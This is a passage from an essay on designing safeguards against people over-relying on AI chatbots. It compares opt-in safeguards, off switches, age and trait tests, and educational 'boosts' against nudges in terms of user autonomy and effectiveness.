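A safeguard that people choose for themselves restricts autonomy the least, but it may reach few of those who need it. People often misjudge how they use AI, and some participants in the chat-history study by Cheng and colleagues wanted to change how they used it after seeing their own history. So a company might get more people to choose a safeguard by first showing them how they use its chatbot. Many chatbots already store the conversations needed for this.

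A behavioural trigger can also be more acceptable when users choose it. A user could agree once to prompts about unread answers, much as some people ask a friend to stop them from ordering another drink. The software would still monitor their behaviour, but they would have chosen this and understood its purpose.

An off switch protects users' autonomy but makes the safeguard less effective. The people who most dislike stopping to think may be the first to use the switch, which would leave the safeguard on mainly for people who were already careful. A company could turn the safeguard back on after each conversation, or remove the switch for questions about drug doses. Both steps protect more people but override more of users' deliberate choices. The second is easier to defend because it depends on the question, not on who asks it.

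The trait test does worst in this comparison. It produces a lasting, often wrong judgement about a user's mind, and the user may never learn of it. Age is easier to explain and to contest, but it doesn't predict over-reliance well among adults. Using age has a different justification for children, because the law already treats them as less able to look after their own interests. The European Parliament wants a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with 13- to 16-year-olds allowed access if their parents consent. But it insists that age checks don't excuse companies from making their products safe by design (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

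### Teaching people instead of steering them

Teaching avoids most of these objections. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with "boosts". A nudge changes the setting so that people tend to choose better, as when a chatbot hides its answer for ten seconds. A boost gives people a skill they can use wherever they like, such as turning "a 0.1% risk" into "one person in 1,000", or checking what other websites say about a source before trusting it.

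Boosts respect autonomy partly because they need people's cooperation. People know when they are being taught a skill, and they can choose not to use it afterwards. A company or school can offer everyone the same lesson without testing them first or storing their scores. The skill also works with other chatbots, whereas a safeguard protects people only in the product that contains it.

The need for cooperation is also the main weakness of these lessons. People who dislike effortful thinking may skip or forget them, and Hertwig has recommended nudges where people lack the ability or motivation to learn. The evidence on AI lessons is mixed, and a practical workshop had better results than a short text. No general lesson will show patients that a plausible dose is wrong if they don't know the drug. They can learn to look up doses, but each check takes time they may prefer to spend on something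 else.
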